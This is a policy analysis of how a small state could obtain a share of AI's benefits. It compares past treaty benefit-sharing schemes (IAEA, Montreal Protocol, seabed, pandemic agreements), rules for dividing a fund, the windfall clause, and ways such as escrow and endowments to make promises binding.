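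Article IV of the nuclear treaty, the NPT, sets no amount or deadline for the help it promises. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme comes closest to delivering that help. It is older than the treaty and also helps states outside it, such as Pakistan, which has never joined. IAEA members pay voluntarily into the programme's main fund. They have recently aimed for a little under €100 million a year and have usually paid more than 90 per cent of the target.

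Much of this work is outside power generation, such as helping hospitals treat cancer with radiation. In the 1990s the agency also helped rid Zanzibar's main island of tsetse flies by releasing sterilised males. These benefits are real, but €100 million shared among 150 recipients is less than €700,000 each. Many developing countries also complain that export controls prevent the exchange Article IV promised them. Suppliers reply that the article never entitled anyone to sensitive technology on demand. Its wording is too vague to settle the dispute, and an AI treaty that promised the "fullest possible" access would invite the same dispute.

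The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was much more specific. It gave developing countries that used little of the ozone-destroying chemicals ten more years to meet its limits. China and India still stayed out because they did not want to pay to switch to substitutes. Both joined after the parties agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays "agreed incremental costs", such as the difference between making refrigerators with the old chemical and making them with a new one.

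Richer parties to the Montreal Protocol owe its Multilateral Fund contributions based on the scale the UN uses to divide its own costs, rather than choosing how much to give each year. The fund's executive committee has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones. The fund also pays for a national ozone office in nearly every developing country, including very small ones. If the promised money or technology does not arrive, a developing country can notify the other parties that it cannot comply, and they must consider its case before starting proceedings against it.

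Small island states gained from the ozone fund, although they could not have forced rich countries to create it. China and India had the bargaining power, and the resulting rules applied to everyone. Compliance was imperfect. In 2018 scientists reported new emissions of a banned chemical, and later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. Ozone depletion was also an easier problem than AI, because fairly few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were becoming available.

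The seabed promise was the most ambitious of the four. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the deep seabed, beyond any country's jurisdiction, to be the "common heritage of mankind". An international authority would license mining, run its own mining company and share the revenue. It could also require private miners to sell it their technology. The United States and most other industrial countries refused to join on these terms.

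In 1994, before the convention took effect, governments revised the seabed rules. They removed compulsory technology sales and production limits, and gave groups of states on the authority's council, including major investors, the power to block decisions. Most industrial countries other than the United States then joined. No commercial mine has opened under the authority, so it has had no mining revenue to distribute. Contractors have paid for training, and the authority has reserved some explored sites for developing countries. Nauru and Tonga have sponsored companies to explore these reserved sites.

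In 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining licences under American law. Nauru and Tonga sponsor subsidiaries of a Canadian company that soon applied for one through its American branch. If mining starts outside the International Seabed Authority's system, the fund for humanity's share could remain empty even after the industry becomes profitable.

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's network because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Other countries needed the samples, so Indonesia had leverage. Under rules that states agreed in 2011, companies that use WHO's influenza network together contribute about $28 million a year and sign contracts to supply vaccines in a future pandemic. The rules have had modest success. The money has paid for laboratories and training, but no influenza pandemic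 has yet tested the contracts.

Those rules did not cover Covid-19. COVAX, an international scheme to share vaccines, planned to deliver about two billion doses in 2021 but did not reach one billion until January 2022. Rich countries had already bought much of the early supply, and India restricted exports from the scheme's main manufacturer.

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 in an attempt to do better. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their production of relevant vaccines, medicines and tests, at least half of it as a donation. Governments left the detailed terms to an annex, which negotiators were due to submit in May 2026. No products have yet been supplied under the agreement, because it cannot open for signature until the World Health Assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications.

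### What made delivery more reliable?

Payments were most reliable when states owed them under a formula, recipients shared control of the spending, and the money paid for something specific. The providers also gained, since every country benefited from a thicker ozone layer and chemical companies in rich countries sold the substitutes. The seabed promise depended on profits from an industry that did not exist yet, and COVAX depended on manufacturers and governments giving up scarce goods during an emergency.

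Four cases cannot prove a general rule, but broader research supports the same conclusion. Scholefield and colleagues cite work by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that treaties have been more effective when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. Foreign aid without enforcement has a poor record. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of their national income, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded that target in 2023.

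For AI, this favours a small fund with compulsory contributions over a large promise to share future profits. It also favours paying for things the recipient can count, such as salaries, cables and months of computing time.

### How should a fund be divided?

Suppose a treaty creates a fund that pays out $100 billion a year. The world has about 8.2 billion people and the UN has 193 members. The table shows what three invented countries would receive under three rules.

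| Rule | State C: 100,000 people | State A: 5 million people | A poor country of 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amount per person | $1.2 million | $61 million | $2.4 billion |
| Equal amount per state | $518 million | $518 million | $518 million |
| $5 million per state, then the rest per person | $6.2 million | $65 million | $2.4 billion |

Under the first rule, each person's share is worth about $12. Under the second, it is worth $5,181 in State C and $2.59 in the large poor country. Dennis and colleagues list the choice between these rules among the questions any sharing scheme would have to answer.

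State C's government would have a weak argument if it claimed an equal share on the grounds that states are legal equals. States have equal standing in law partly so that none can rule another. That purpose doesn't justify giving less to a poor family in the large country, whose need is just as great as that of a family in State C. Small states have more than half the votes in the UN General Assembly, so they might be able to pass an equal split among states, but that would give donors a good reason to keep their money.

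An equal amount per person is fairer, and one argument for it does not depend on charity. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents profit sharing partly as compensation for the human labour and creativity behind AI, since developers train their systems on material that people have produced over centuries. Nobody can say exactly how much each person contributed, so an equal share is a reasonable approximation. A fund that paid people in proportion to their data would favour English speakers and give State C almost nothing.

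But a per-person rule gives State A's wealthy citizens as much as State C's poor ones. If the fund's purpose is to reduce poverty, the money should go to poor people wherever they live. According to Dennis and colleagues, nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty. Dividing $100 billion among them would give each about $143, which could make a large difference to someone living on $2 a day.

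Small states have a good claim to slightly more than a population-based share, because costs such as the incident desk do not fall with population, and $1.2 million might not cover them all. The third rule addresses this by giving every state $5 million first, which uses less than 1 per cent of the fund and costs the large poor country about $19 million, or nine cents a person. The fund could save money by paying the $5 million only to states that need it, which would exclude State A.

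The fund would also have to decide who receives the money within each country. Direct payments to households bypass a corrupt or overstretched ministry, but they would let outsiders decide how a large sum is spent in another country. In State C, the government could receive the fixed payment, because only it can run an incident desk, and households could receive the per-person share.

### Will the winner still pay?

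Any promise to share future profits from AI has a commitment problem, because the party making it may later have no reason to keep it. Suppose a leading power promises $100 billion a year while it still needs other countries' markets, chip-making machines and votes. Breaking the promise would cost it $150 billion a year in lost cooperation, so it pays. Its companies then build AI systems far ahead of anyone else's, and it no longer needs much from other countries. Breaking the promise now costs it only $20 billion a year, so it would save $80 billion a year by stopping the payments.

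In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the related problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive AI lead to threaten their survival. They stress that such a lead may never be technically possible, but they identify two difficulties that would also apply to a promise to share benefits. Today's penalties could become trivial to a country that gained so much power, and the country's leaders or their aims could change.

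A country that leads in AI can back away from sharing the benefits even without a decisive lead. In 2024 the Biden administration and several companies announced the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, with $100 million for training and wider access in developing countries. The next administration closed the government's main aid agency in 2025 and focused on exporting American AI.

### Agreeing before anyone has won

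A small state could negotiate for its share early. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that some solutions, including agreements to share power after AI overtakes people, are feasible only if work on them starts before AI begins to speed up its own progress.

Agreeing in advance to share the benefits is like buying insurance. Suppose two powers each have an even chance of winning a prize worth 1,000, and the loser gets nothing. If they agree that the winner will pay the loser 200, each still expects 500 on average, but neither risks ending up with nothing. A cautious government would accept this deal before the race is over. Afterwards the winner would have no reason to sign it, and a power already confident of winning might not sign it now.

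State C has no chance of winning the race, so it cannot offer either power this kind of insurance. The two powers could protect each other and leave everyone else out. A small state has to base its claim on something else, such as the risks its people also bear, or on something the powers want from it, such as a signature or a site for a data centre. Asking early, while the leading powers are competing for support, would still help State C.

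### The windfall clause

AI companies could also commit in advance to sharing the benefits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that companies promise to give away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could explain them. A longer report of the same name (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) explains that joining would be voluntary, but the promise would then be legally binding.

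The amount owed would depend on a company's yearly profit as a share of the world's total output, with rates applied in bands, as with income tax. The company would owe nothing on profit up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profit between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent of profit between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent of profit above that.

The 2019 paper gives an example set in 2060, in 2010 dollars, in which world output is $268 trillion and one company earns $5 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion), and 20 per cent of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, or about $60 for each person alive today. State C's share would be about $6 million.

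At more ordinary levels of profit, the clause would raise very little. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a company with a profit of $200 billion would owe 1 per cent of $80 billion, or $800 million. If that were split equally among the world's people, State C would receive less than $10,000. A small state should therefore treat the clause as insurance against a future of extreme profits and fund its budget from other sources.

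O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company law would allow the promise because its expected cost is low when a company makes it. Assuming that a company in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of reaching such profits, they calculate an expected cost of about $650 million in 2010 dollars, only about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. This argument weakens as huge profits become more likely. If the chance rose to 20 per cent, the expected cost would be twenty times as high, and shareholders would have a stronger case against the promise.

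Some critics would rather tax the profits, so that elected governments decide how to spend them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes may be better overall, but point out that a company can sign a clause without waiting for a political majority. They add that the clause could send money abroad, which most taxes do not. This second point matters more to State C, because American voters would probably expect American taxes to pay for American needs.

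Companies might also avoid the promise through accounting, or break it. OpenAI once had a related arrangement that capped investors' returns and directed anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025, as the company's value rose sharply, it replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The nonprofit kept about 26 per cent, which may prove very valuable, but it has no general duty to divide the money among the world's people. The change shows that a company can readily revise a promise about distant profits once those profits seem closer.

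### Could a state lock itself in?

Patell and Guest examine several ways to make a promise more believable. A government can stake its reputation by promising in public, but a state with a decisive lead might care less about its reputation. A government can also spend money now to show good faith, but a state that planned to cheat later would also be willing to do this.

Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a state can recover by keeping its word. For example, it could put assets in escrow with an independent third party that returns them only if the state keeps its promise. If the money were returned on a fixed date, the state could wait for it and then cheat. They therefore suggest keeping AI chips abroad indefinitely. The United States could use the chips remotely, and the country holding them could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

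In a benefit-sharing agreement, State B might host the deposited chips, but it would need real control over who could operate them. The size of the deposit is a larger difficulty. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a promise of $100 billion a year for ever is worth about $2 trillion today. A state that feared no other penalty would save that much by defaulting, so the escrow would have to be at least as large. A promise of $1 billion a year for ten years is worth about $7.7 billion, and an escrow of $8 billion could secure it. Chips lose value quickly, so the depositor would have to keep adding new ones.

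Patell and Guest acknowledge that an aggressive state with powerful AI might also take its deposit back by force. The holder could threaten to destroy the chips first, but destroying them would punish the aggressor without compensating anyone in State C. They consider escrow speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to agree to it today.

Their other approach is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes it difficult or impossible to break a promise later. They discuss AI systems that would refuse to help attack other countries, and warn that nobody can yet build such systems reliably or prove to a rival that no systems without this restriction exist. A simpler equivalent for benefit sharing is to hand over something the provider cannot take back, such as a downloadable model. But nobody can recall a downloaded model that turns out to be dangerous, so this suits older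 and weaker models better than frontier ones.

Money can also work this way if the provider pays it in advance. In 1987 Australia, New Zealand and Britain joined Tuvalu in creating a trust fund with about A$27 million. It has since grown to well over A$150 million and pays part of the government's budget in good years. An endowment of about $30 million that earned 4 per cent a year could give State C $1.2 million annually. A later American president could not cancel it, provided the money was invested outside American control.

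A state that receives an endowment can still lose it. Nauru set up trusts to replace its income from phosphate, but lost most of the money through bad investments and overspending. The board of Tuvalu's fund includes members from the donor countries as well as Tuvalu, which limits the government's freedom but has probably helped to protect the capital.

### What is on offer now?

China has made the most specific recent offer. In July 2026 Xi Jinping promised 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which cites the Chinese outlet Caixin. He also promised AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, and said China would help 30 countries use Mazu, its AI system for weather warnings.

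If the 5,000 places were spread evenly over about 130 developing countries, each would get roughly eight a year. That is a tiny number for Nigeria but more than twice State C's entire digital staff. The weather warnings could be even more valuable to an island in the path of cyclones. The five years have barely begun, so it is too early to judge delivery. China can choose the students, the courses and the 30 countries, which makes the offer closer to the IAEA's voluntary programme than to the Montreal fund.

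UN funding is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI to build skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries, with a target of $3 billion that donors would still have to pledge and pay. Even if they paid the full amount, dividing it equally among the world's people would give State C about $37,000 in total. The UN could do more for small states by paying for shared services, such as regional evaluators.

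At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa. Dennis and colleagues judge that none of the schemes they examined is large or inclusive enough to count as a global system of benefit sharing. They would start with digital infrastructure and narrow applications for health care or farming, which are useful now and carry little risk.

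Announcements like these usually give the number of places or the size of a fund, because those figures are available immediately. State C would learn more by checking two years later how many of its officials had taken a course and were still in their jobs, and whether a cyclone warning had reached the outer islands in time. State C and its neighbours could publish the results together each year, so that a provider who fell behind would at least have to explain why.

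In a treaty negotiation, State C could ask for a version of the national ozone office, with the treaty's fund paying the salary of one AI official in every poor small state. If that cost $60,000 a year in each of 50 states, the programme would cost $3 million a year. State C could also ask for the Montreal rule on finance, so that nobody could penalise it for a missed report while the salary was unpaid. The leading powers might not value State C's reports much, but they would have little reason to stop funding them at such a low cost.
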